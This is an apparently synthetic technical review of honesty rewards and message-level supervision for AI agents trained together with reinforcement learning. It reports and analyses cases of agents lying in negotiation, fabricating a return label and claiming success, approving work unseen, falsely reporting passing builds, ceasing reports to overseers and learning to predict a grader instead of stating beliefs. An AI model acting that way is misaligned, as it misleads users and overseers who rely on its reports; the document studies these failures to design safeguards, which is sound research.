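# Per-agent honesty rewards and message-level supervision in team reinforcement learning

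## Why a team reward can pay for dishonest messages

Team reinforcement learning trains several AI agents together on the result they achieve as a group. The agents are usually copies of one language model. They divide up a task, such as repairing a large program, and tell one another what they have found. A training algorithm then adjusts the model according to a score for the finished work. This score, the team reward, need not depend on whether the agents' messages were true. Per-agent honesty rewards and message-level supervision are meant to fix this. An honesty reward raises or lowers an agent's score according to the honesty of its messages, while message-level supervision assesses messages one at a time instead of grading only the attempt as a whole.

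A message is truthful if it agrees with the facts and honest if it agrees with what its sender believes, so an agent with a faulty instrument can send an honest message that is false. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in the receiver, the agent that acts on the message. A sender can deceive with a false statement or with a misleading selection of true ones.

### Training a team on one reward

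Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train teams in a clean version of this set-up. Each agent has a private input and its own copy of the tools, and no agent sees another's reasoning or tool results. Information passes between agents only when a sender writes a message and a receiver chooses to read it. In one task, each of four agents holds a private whole number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. All four agents receive the same reward, which is 0 for a failure and, for a success, 1 minus a penalty of at most 0.25 for the tokens (word fragments) the team generated.

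Learning proceeds by policy-gradient updates. The policy is the model regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces complete attempts, and each update makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse-than-average attempts less likely. Jha and colleagues let eight independent teams try each problem. If $R_g$ is the reward of team $g$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, the advantage of team $g$ is, apart from a small constant in the denominator,

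$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

The update gives this same weight to every token any team member wrote, in messages or elsewhere, regardless of whether a particular message helped or was true. When a team does well, its false messages therefore become more likely, along with everything else it wrote.

The same flat scheme works at a much larger scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, using one collective advantage and no estimate of what any single agent contributed. In both systems, the per-agent reward (the score that updates one agent) is the team reward.

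Three training algorithms recur in the literature on honesty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) usually keeps that limit and uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem as its baseline, as in the formula above. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from the model's own fresh outputs, while DPO is usually off-policy and learns from outputs collected beforehand.

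### When the truth serves its sender

Team training does not always encourage lying. Suppose a sender knows some fact, a receiver must choose an action, and both are rewarded with the action's real value given that fact. A competent receiver that believes the truth will choose the best action available, so the sender cannot gain by deceiving it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the smallest possible case. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability, only the sender knows which, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the receiver guesses and both earn 0.5 on average. With a two-symbol channel and an agreed code, both earn 1, and neither can do better by departing from the code. But it is also stable for the sender to emit noise and the receiver to ignore it, since neither can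 improve the outcome alone. A code with the two symbols swapped also earns just as much, so the reward favors informative messages whether or not they are true in their dictionary sense.

Results from trained teams on Jha and colleagues' list-building task support the prediction. A wrong number spoils the list for everyone, and under the shared reward the teams reached 93% success on new problems. By the end of training, about 80% of the teams had settled on a single broadcast from each agent. The models were small (0.6 billion parameters in this task), each condition had one training run, and the experiment measured success and message patterns, not honesty directly. Still, it shows that a team reward can teach agents to share private facts accurately enough for the team to use them.

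If a receiver habitually under-reacts to mild warnings, a sender can improve the result for everyone by exaggerating, even under a perfect reward. When receivers respond correctly, the argument that a team reward encourages honesty still depends on three conditions, each of which can fail: the reward must measure the real result, the agents must share it fully, and the sender must face no penalty of its own.

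### Opposed private payoffs

Agents that work together may still have partly separate interests. A purchasing agent and a sales agent, for instance, both want a deal but want different prices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) described communication as easiest when agents' interests are fully shared, and listed incentives to misrepresent among the difficulties that arise when interests conflict. In the experiments in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents failed to negotiate through a channel of arbitrary symbols that carried no penalty to send, whereas agents that took each other's reward into account learned to use the channel.

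A theorem that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982 quantifies the effect. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to act on exactly that number, and the sender wants an action that is higher by a bias $b$. In equilibrium, the sender can credibly report only which of $N$ intervals contains the number, even if the channel can carry more messages. $N$ is the largest integer satisfying $2bN(N-1) < 1$. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a bias of 0.05 leaves three distinguishable messages, a bias of 0.1 leaves two, and a bias of 0.25 leaves one, which conveys nothing.

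The theorem assumes a receiver that discounts messages by exactly the right amount. Language models do not reliably do this, and a false claim may benefit the sender if the receiver is trusting. In 3,270 negotiations between language agents, *PieArena* (2026) found that the side that lied more per message tended to take a larger share of the gains. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two sides' lying rates was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains. This association is small and does not establish that lying caused the larger share.

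*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap commodity such as rice or salt. Each has a private limit, the highest price the buyer should pay or the lowest the seller should accept. The buyer's limit always exceeds the seller's, so a deal can benefit both. In each round, both simultaneously submit an offer and a free-form message. If the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they never reach a deal, both earn nothing.

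The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with CISPO, a related method that caps each token's weight in the update without excluding any token. They trained the buyer alone against a fixed seller, the seller alone against a fixed buyer, and both roles in self-play with shared weights. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, read each conversation, knowing both true limits, and scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholds unfavourable facts without misleading) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest).

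| Who was trained | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty, 0–4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer only | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller only | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller only | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |
| Self-play | GRPO | +0.15 | seller −0.24, buyer no clear change |
| Self-play | CISPO | +0.23 | seller −0.43, buyer −0.12 |

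The single-role figures come from the condition used in training, in which the trained side knew both limits and its opponent knew only a range. The self-play figures come from games in which each side knew only its own limit. The seller trained with CISPO closed deals at an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Self-play also favoured the seller, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The main text of the study reports that this reduced total welfare by up to 0.14 of the surplus. In the appendix, the 0.14 is for a jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and the loss in the corresponding games between two trained sides is 0.08.

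Part of the decline in honesty shown in the table may reflect harder bargaining under friendly words rather than lying in the strict sense. In one pair of examples, the opening messages before and after self-play training are almost equally bland, and both mention a fair price, but the offer changed. The trained seller asked 7.00 dollars of a buyer whose limit was 6.17, and its honesty rating for the game was 0, against 2 for the untrained seller. The size of the decline also depends on technical choices. When the researchers stopped converting rewards to ranks before the update, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's barely changed.

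The study has other limits. It trained one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the honesty scores came from an AI judge. The games were one-shot, so no liar met the same partner again. Because the players were opponents, the study supports conclusions about teams only where members have conflicting private payoffs.

Agents can also become more deceptive without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts in 50 invented bidding scenarios, where a client chose a winner from public statements alone. After a session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its strategy, which was stored as text. One such revision, with no instruction to deceive, raised Qwen3-Max's win rate from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 52% to 68%. However, deception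 was common from the start. Agents told to reflect on honest strategies could also win often, though what they learned carried over less well to new scenarios. GPT-4o acted as both the client and the auditor that counted the lies.

Incentives do not always have such a visible effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model deceived in 21% of cases before training and in 23–25% after fine-tuning or DPO directed at business outcomes. The sampling uncertainty was large, so the experiments cannot rule out either a moderate effect or no effect. The bargaining result shows a possible effect of optimising a private payoff, which may not occur in every setting.

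### A grader that can be fooled

Agents with identical interests can still gain from a false message if the reward does not measure the real result. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to the user's friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, sent it and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for task completion. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents similar conduct in several domains. In some of its logs, a search returned nothing and the agent then gave the user a confident figure. Neither study trained agents on such scores, but training on them would reinforce the fabrication.

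Agents that check one another can have the same problem. In the experiments in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the feedback marked a rule-following checker as wrong in 87% of episodes for rejecting work it could not inspect. Approving unseen work therefore earned more reward.

In an invented example, a team of agents has to deliver a working build, a version of a program that is ready to run. The tester has run the tests and knows that the build fails. If the tester reports "fail", the team returns to the repairs, sometimes runs out of time, and earns an average reward of 0.4. If the tester reports "pass", the team submits at once. An automatic grader accepts 70% of such reports, and the team earns 1 for an accepted report and 0 for a rejected one. The lie therefore earns the team 0.7 on average, 0.3 more than the honest report.

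Because of this difference, a policy-gradient method steadily pushes the tester towards reporting "pass" when the build fails. Let $q$ be the probability of this false report. The average team reward is then $0.4 + 0.3q$. Before any rescaling, the reward for a false "pass" is $0.3(1-q)$ above that average, and the reward for an honest "fail" is $0.3q$ below it. Both differences push $q$ upwards, whatever its present value.

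The push toward lying is weak while lies are rare, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. If $q$ is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a lie. Once lies appear in most groups, the drift speeds up. So a model that stays honest for the first part of training may still become dishonest later.

The tester and its teammates all gain from the false report, and the loss falls on whoever relies on the build. Because no member of the team has a private motive, sharing the reward more fully would change nothing. If a better grader accepted fewer than 40% of false reports, honest reporting would earn more reward without a separate honesty term. A better grader is the obvious fix when the true state of the work is easy to verify. The problem remains for tasks where no such grader exists or checking takes too many resources.

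### A private cost of finding or passing on information

An agent sometimes has to work to get the information it reports. The tester may need an hour of computing time to run the tests, and if that hour counts against its own score while the benefit goes to others, it has a reason to skip them. If it reports "pass" without running any tests, the report is dishonest even when the build works, because it implies knowledge that the tester lacks. In the experiments in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), several language models bought fewer facts on a teammate's behalf as the private price rose.

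Individual rewards can also discourage agents from sharing facts they already hold, when only their teammates benefit. Jha and colleagues repeated the list-building task, this time rewarding each agent only if its own submitted list was correct. An agent's number was then useful only to its teammates. More and more agents read the incoming numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. The success rate was 13%, compared with 93% under the shared reward. In a second task, a search through branching rooms for an exit, individual rewards did about as well as the shared one, because any agent could reach the exit by itself and reports from the others helped it do so.

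This incentive usually leads to silence, which is deceptive only if the omission misleads but can be serious even when it isn't. Zarov and colleagues tested their team-trained model in simulated situations that called for a report to human overseers. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee. Early in training, every run produced at least one report to an independent inspector; from the hundredth training step onwards, at most 7% of runs contained any report to the inspector or appeal to the committee. In another, involving a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. Reports of a falsified safety document dipped and then recovered. The agents still almost always refused to commit the harmful acts themselves. The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments do not isolate that cause.

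### The objective for a single agent

The available remedies all modify one expression. For agent $i$, the general training objective is

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[R + w_H H_i - w_D D_i\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the team reward and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over attempts. $H_i$ is the honesty term, positive for honest messages from agent $i$ and zero or negative for dishonest ones. $D_i$ is the penalty from a lie detector, a classifier that scores how likely a message is to be deceptive. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy $\pi$ under training moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed earlier version of the model. The weights $w_H$, $w_D$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these three terms. Plain team training sets $w_H$ and $w_D$ to zero.

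A truthfulness reward supplies $H_i$, and training against a lie detector or a probe (a detector that reads the model's internal activations) supplies $D_i$. Holding agents close to a trusted policy means choosing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and raising $\beta$. A small $\beta$ does not guarantee honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents with a KL penalty at a weight of 0.001, and the agents still became less honest. Message-level supervision can either score each message through $H_i$ or change how the algorithm distributes $R$, by replacing the uniform advantage with message credit, an estimate of how much one message altered the team's final reward. Message credit separates useful messages from those that have no effect, but if $R$ is faulty, the credit is too. In the tester's case, the false "pass" would receive the credit for the extra 0.3.

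Ignoring the KL penalty, the tester does better by reporting honestly only if the honesty term and the detector penalty together favour "fail" over "pass" by more than 0.3. Both terms depend on a procedure that can identify the false "pass" as dishonest, even though the grader misses it seven times out of ten.

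## Deciding what counts as an honest message and measuring it

An honesty term can reward honest messages only if some procedure separates them from dishonest ones, so a designer must first choose what that procedure measures. In the build example, suppose a teammate asks the tester whether the build is ready. The build fails its tests, and the reply can go wrong in four ways.

| Kind of message | What the tester has seen | What the tester writes | True? | Does the tester believe it? |
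|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A clean log that, unknown to the tester, comes from an older build | "All tests pass." | No | Yes |
| Disbelieved statement | A log with two failures | "All tests pass." | No | No |
| Misleading truth | A log with two failures | "It compiles cleanly and the new login page works." | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | A log with two failures | "The build is uploaded." | Yes | Yes |

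"All tests pass" appears once as an honest mistake and once as a lie, and the two cases differ only in the tester's evidence. A penalty on false statements punishes both. That may be useful, since it gives the tester a reason to check which build the log belongs to, but it rewards truthfulness rather than honesty. A true statement can also be dishonest. A tester that misreads a clean log as a failure but still reports a pass is saying something true that it believes is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a "knowing falsehood", which it defines as a statement the model believes to be false, whatever the facts. The definition excludes misleading truths.

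Terms vary for messages that contain no false sentence. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts deliberately omitting key information as a lie, while *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the older word "paltering" for literally true statements meant to mislead. Open refusal differs from both. A tester that writes "I can't comment on the tests" withholds the result, but the teammate knows that something is missing.

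These distinctions matter in practice because agents use the indirect forms. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had personal agents negotiate over a simulated office chat about which employee would take which task. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a certain colleague, although one of the two employees had to. A chairing agent pressed everyone for reasons. Of 140 such agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee from working with the colleague. Of these, 107 either made a false claim about skills or schedules or gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason, though no one had told them to deceive. A check for false sentences would not catch the true considerations, and the researchers could tell they were misleading only because they had planted the real reason.

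Outside such planted scenarios, people often disagree about what is misleading. Liang and colleagues asked human annotators to label paltering, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha, a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. An AI judge matched the human majority in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. A reward based on such labels is therefore fairly reliable for blatant cases but much less reliable for borderline ones.

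### Scoring the words or their effect

A designer can measure how sentences change the receiver's beliefs instead of classifying the sentences themselves. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in four kinds of conversation: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and dividing up a set of items. In the first three, the relevant state of the world is a list of five yes-or-no facts.

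Three of their measures come from an AI judge that knows the facts and reads each of the sender's messages. The other two use a language model to estimate the receiver's beliefs before and after each message. Let $\phi$ be the list of the facts' truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, let $b_t$ be the receiver's estimated beliefs after message $t$, and let $n$ be the number of messages. $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the list $x$. The researchers then asked people to rate a sample of the dialogues for deception from 1 to 5 and correlated each measure with the ratings.

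| Measure | What it computes | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge says give false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the change in belief, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert b_t - b_{t-1} \rVert_1$ | 0.738 |
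| Belief misalignment | Average increase in the receiver's error, $\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$ | 0.788 |

Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, at 0.788, but the sample was small, with 20 annotators and 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. If the dialogues are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance. The measures' names also leave out details of the prompts. The falsehood count, for example, looks like a check of facts, but the judge was asked whether a response gave "deliberately false information", which also depends on the sender's intention.

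Deceptive regret is flawed as a penalty because it counts any change in the listener's beliefs, including corrections. In one published dialogue, a seller answers every question about a house truthfully, and the buyer goes from two wrong beliefs to none. Deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for that task, while belief misalignment is −0.67, correctly indicating that the buyer learned something.

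Belief misalignment has a less obvious defect. Suppose the tester reports to a coordinator on three facts, and the coordinator starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. After three messages, these beliefs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Fact | Truth | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The build compiles | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| The build passes its tests | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
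| The documentation is complete | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

Dividing by three messages gives −0.2/3, or about −0.07. This negative score makes the tester look honest, even though the coordinator now rates a failing build as probably working. The accurate statements about compiling and documentation outweighed the false impression about the tests. A designer could avoid this by summing only the increases in error, which gives 0.3/3 = 0.10, or by giving more weight to facts on which the receiver's decision depends.

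Errors also cancel over time. The formula compares only the first and last beliefs, so if the tester lies in the first message and withdraws the lie in the third, the lie does not affect the result, even if the coordinator submitted the build in between.

Belief misalignment also does not penalize a sender for leaving a false belief in place, though the omission may badly mislead the receiver. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the strength of their measure with a charity worker who never mentions that the charity lacks a full team and has not yet helped 100 children. The dialogue has a deception count of 0 and a belief misalignment of 0.25. But the donor held false beliefs on both points before the conversation and kept them to the end, so the worker's silence added nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from two other facts on which the donor went from a correct belief to a false one.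 One of these was the charity's planned community kitchen, which the worker had described truthfully and at length.

The example also shows that the score depends heavily on the estimate of the receiver's beliefs. In another dialogue, a nutritionist calls exercise one of the most effective ways to boost energy, but the patient ends up doubting that it does, and this doubt accounts for half of the score of 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment can overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker, and understate it when the listener is sceptical. In a team, the receiver learns during training too. If it comes to distrust the tester, the same false report changes its beliefs less, so the score improves even though the tester is no more honest.

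Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled their measures to run from 0 to 1 and reported an average belief misalignment of 0.42 for the house task. This figure should not be read as a rate of deception. Raw scores for the task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, so if the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the receiver's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67, and 0.42 would mean that receivers on average ended up better informed than they began.

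### A false number that still informs

The gap between a message's words and its effect is easiest to see when the sender's motive is known exactly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the sender wants the receiver to choose an action that exceeds the true number by a fixed bias. The models knew the number, the bias and both sides' payoffs. The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models, none of which they trained on the game.

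Under ordinary instructions, the models tended to report the true number plus their bias, rather than the coarse intervals the theorem predicts. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

Almost all of these messages are false if read as reports of the true number, so counting falsehoods would rate them as dishonest. Yet a receiver that has learned the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the number. The researchers measured how much the messages reveal with normalised mutual information, which is 1 if they reveal the number fully, at a resolution of one twentieth, and 0 if they reveal nothing. At the largest bias, 0.12, the pooled score was about 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. A receiver that took the messages at face value would be wrong by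 about 0.12 each time. The same message can therefore be harmless or misleading depending on who reads it. Whether a bare number claims anything about the state is also debatable, since the sender may be naming the action it wants.

Information measures have their own weakness because they depend on decoding the messages correctly. In one variant, the prompt included the number of intervals the theory allows. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 then stated the exact theoretical boundaries in 80% of its messages. The planned scoring program gave an information score of only 0.17 because it took the first number in each message and put interval labels, boundaries and plain values on a single scale. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues made the program handle each format separately, the score was 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. The faulty version had reversed the study's main conclusion. Nothing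 inside the program revealed the mistake, which the researchers caught by reading intervals directly from the text. Training can change how agents write to one another, so a team designer who scores messages through a fitted model of the receiver also risks misreading them.

### Checking what the sender knew

None of the formulas above includes the sender's belief. This omission is harmless when the sender knows all the facts, as the house seller does, because the sender then disbelieves any false statement it makes. Otherwise, a measure of honesty needs separate evidence of what the sender believes.

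Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The model's context may contain clear evidence, such as a test log. The model may answer differently once researchers stop pressuring it, or its training may have required it to learn a fact, as with common knowledge. For a team designer, evidence in the context is usually the easiest to use, because the training code already stores what each agent has seen and can compare the tester's message with the tester's log. *DecepEval* (2026) tests this kind of reporting by asking agents to use tools and then describe the outcome. It counts behaviour as deceptive if it serves the agent's goal and conflicts with either the information available to the agent or the actual state of its surroundings.

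To learn what a model believes about facts that are not in its context, researchers usually ask it in neutral conditions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper samples five answers to each question, discards questions where the answers disagree with the facts, and counts later contradictions of the default belief as lies.

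The most developed version of such a check is KnownLieBench, introduced in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. In 64 of its 112 customer-service cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give, such as a refund to the original card. Before any conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a plain question about what the customer is owed. The prompt states that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. The benchmark scores that model's conversation for lies only if the answer is right.

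The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three private instructions: to resolve the request accurately, to pursue a business objective that favours refusal, or to deny the entitlement with an invented reason. An AI judge looks for false claims and must quote one, and a program checks that the model wrote the quoted words. On 60 conversations, the judge agreed well with human labels, though the human consensus rejected about 9% of its lie verdicts.

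Across 18 models without further training, the average lie rate was about 24–25% with the business objective alone and about 69% with an instruction to deceive. Among the 16 models with published control results, the rate never exceeded 2.1% when they were told to be accurate, so ignorance or a general tendency to make things up cannot explain most of the lying. Models varied widely. With the business objective alone, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. With a distrustful customer, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of cases with the business objective alone and 88% when instructed to deceive, so a model's ability to lie on request is a poor guide to how often it will lie without being told to.

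The benchmark also varied how much the customer trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the lie rate under the incentive stayed near 38% at every level of trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. If honesty were measured by the effects of messages, these agents would have appeared to change a lot, even though only the customers had changed.

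The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement. If an agent invents a fee or a deadline, the check does not establish that the agent knew the claim was false. The main reason to think it did is the low rate in the control condition. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the count using only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed the entitlement. Across 15 models, the rate under the incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. Under the judge's instructions, leaving out the owed option, or steering the customer elsewhere with true statements, is never a false claim, so an agent could score as perfectly honest by talking only about store credit.

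A correct answer beforehand does not prove what the model believed when it wrote a particular message. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, and it treats no single method of verifying belief as sufficient. Asking a question can also change the belief it is meant to reveal, for example when the researcher supplies part of the answer.

Some messages involve no settled belief. For example, a tester that reports a pass without running the tests does not contradict anything it knows. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference to truth by comparing the probability $p$ that a model privately assigns to a statement with its public claim $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their index is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ over many statements. A value near 1 means that the model's claims are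 only weakly correlated with its beliefs. A penalty based on this index would have to keep the sign of $r$, because a model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has $r = -1$, which gives an index of 0 and therefore no penalty.

Claims made without information can be more common than claims that contradict known facts. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B before and after training on human feedback that rewarded user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a wanted feature, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still claimed that the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. An honesty check that looks only for contradictions with known facts would miss the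 claims made without information.

Promises need their own test, because when an agent announces what it will do, there is no fact yet to check the message against. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of language agents in a group contribution game, compares the message with the agent's later action instead. It counts a deception when the stated and actual contributions differ by more than 5 tokens, the game's currency, or by more than 25% of the stated amount. This test is easy to automate, but it cannot distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

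### Paying for truth to obtain honesty

Even if an agent's beliefs can be measured in a test, rewarding the agent for stating them throughout training is difficult. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it names the possibility that the agent considers most likely. A reward can depend only on what the developer observes, which includes the agent's message and perhaps the fact itself, but normally not the agent's belief. If two testers with different beliefs send the same message about the same build, a reward computed from the message and the build must be the same for both. Developers therefore cannot use a reward based on behaviour to directly reward agents for stating their beliefs.

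Rewarding correct reports can still produce honesty indirectly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on reports from linesmen and earns a reward for every call that a flawless video review later confirms. The referee does best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest call even when it turns out to be wrong. The same holds for a tester that thinks there is an 80% chance that the build fails. If a correct report earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, reporting "fail" earns 0.8 on average and reporting "pass" earns 0.2. The developer never has to know the 80% figure. The argument assumes that the rest of the reward does not outweigh the reward for correct reports.

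An all-or-nothing payment draws out only the tester's best guess, so a tester that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both write "fail". Proper scoring rules, which statisticians developed to reward honest forecasts, can draw out the degree of confidence as well. Suppose the tester states a probability $r$ that the build fails, and pays a charge of $(1-r)^2$ if it fails and $r^2$ if it does not. If its real belief is $p$, the expected charge is

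$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2,$$

which is smallest at $r = p$. Friedl and colleagues point to this literature but confine their own results to plain assertions, which are closer to how language models usually talk.

The indirect route depends on the labels that decide which reports are correct. Random mistakes do limited damage. If the checker is wrong at random in 20% of cases, a tester that is certain of a failure still expects a reward of 0.8 for reporting it and 0.2 for denying it. Systematic mistakes can do more damage even when they are rarer. Suppose the checker is wrong in only 5% of cases, but all of them are builds that crash on an operating system it never runs. A tester that has learned this will report "pass" for those builds, because the checker always marks them as passing. For a yes-or-no question on which the agent is certain, honesty always has the higher expected reward only if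 the labels are right more than half the time in every kind of case the agent can recognise.

The automatic grader in the build example does not meet this condition. It accepts 70% of failing builds, so if its verdict also served as the truth label, a tester with a failing build would earn the honesty reward 70% of the time if it lied and 30% of the time if it told the truth. The reward would therefore strengthen the incentive to lie.

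Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator will conclude instead of what the agent believes. The theorem concerns idealised agents that behave optimally under every change in their circumstances, and it assumes that the agent and developer describe the world with the same variables. Current models fall short of that ideal, so they may learn the evaluator's mistakes only partly.

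A further theorem covers labels that are perfect throughout training. Suppose the checker never errs on the small builds used in training but would wrongly approve some larger ones. Reporting one's belief and predicting the checker's verdict then earn identical rewards on every training example, and the two diverge only when the team moves on to large builds. If the training method does not favour one kind of agent over another when both perform equally well, it may produce either. The theorem does not establish how likely each outcome is, and it does not rule out methods that select agents on something other than behaviour, such as the internal activations that a probe reads.

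## Adding a truthfulness term to each agent's reward

The simplest truthfulness term subtracts a fixed penalty λ from an agent's reward whenever a checker finds a message from that agent dishonest. In each agent's objective, λ replaces $w_H$, and $H_i$ is −1 for a penalized message and 0 otherwise. To deter lying, the penalty has to outweigh what an agent gains from a lie, and it has to reach the agent that wrote the lie.

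### How large the penalty must be

In the build example, a tester that knows the build fails earns 0.4 on average by saying so and 0.7 by reporting a pass. Suppose a checker compares each report with the tester's log. It catches a lie with probability $p$, its true positive rate, and wrongly charges an honest message with probability $f$, its false positive rate. Lying then earns $0.7 - \lambda p$ on average, and honesty earns $0.4 - \lambda f$. Lying pays as long as

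$$\lambda(p - f) < 0.3.$$

| Lies caught ($p$) | Honest messages charged ($f$) | λ must exceed | Average charge per honest message at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 |

A few false alarms hardly matter when the checker is good, but when it is weak, a 5% false positive rate doubles the penalty needed and takes away three quarters of the 0.4 that an honest tester earns. If the detection rate $p$ is no higher than the false positive rate $f$, no penalty works.

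The penalties also add up across messages. At λ = 6 and $f$ = 0.05, a tester that sends ten honest messages loses 3 on average, although the team reward is at most 1. If silence carries no penalty, an honest message is worth sending only when it adds more than 0.30 to the team reward. A heavy penalty with a weak checker therefore teaches agents to say little. A flat bonus for every message that passes the check would instead encourage agents to send unnecessary messages.

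Agents also need a way to admit that they do not know without being penalized. *TruthRL* (2025), which trains a single model to answer questions, gives a reward of −1 for a false answer and 0 for an admission of ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1, answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of λ for a false answer, this threshold becomes λ/(1+λ), so a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%.

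The catch rate $p$ must be high enough for each kind of lie the tester can distinguish. If the checker never runs a particular operating system, $\lambda p$ is zero for lies about that system, however large $\lambda$ is. The gap of 0.3 isn't fixed either. If the tester learns to write false reports that the grader accepts 90% of the time, the gap grows to 0.5, and at $p = 0.7$ the penalty $\lambda$ must exceed 0.71.

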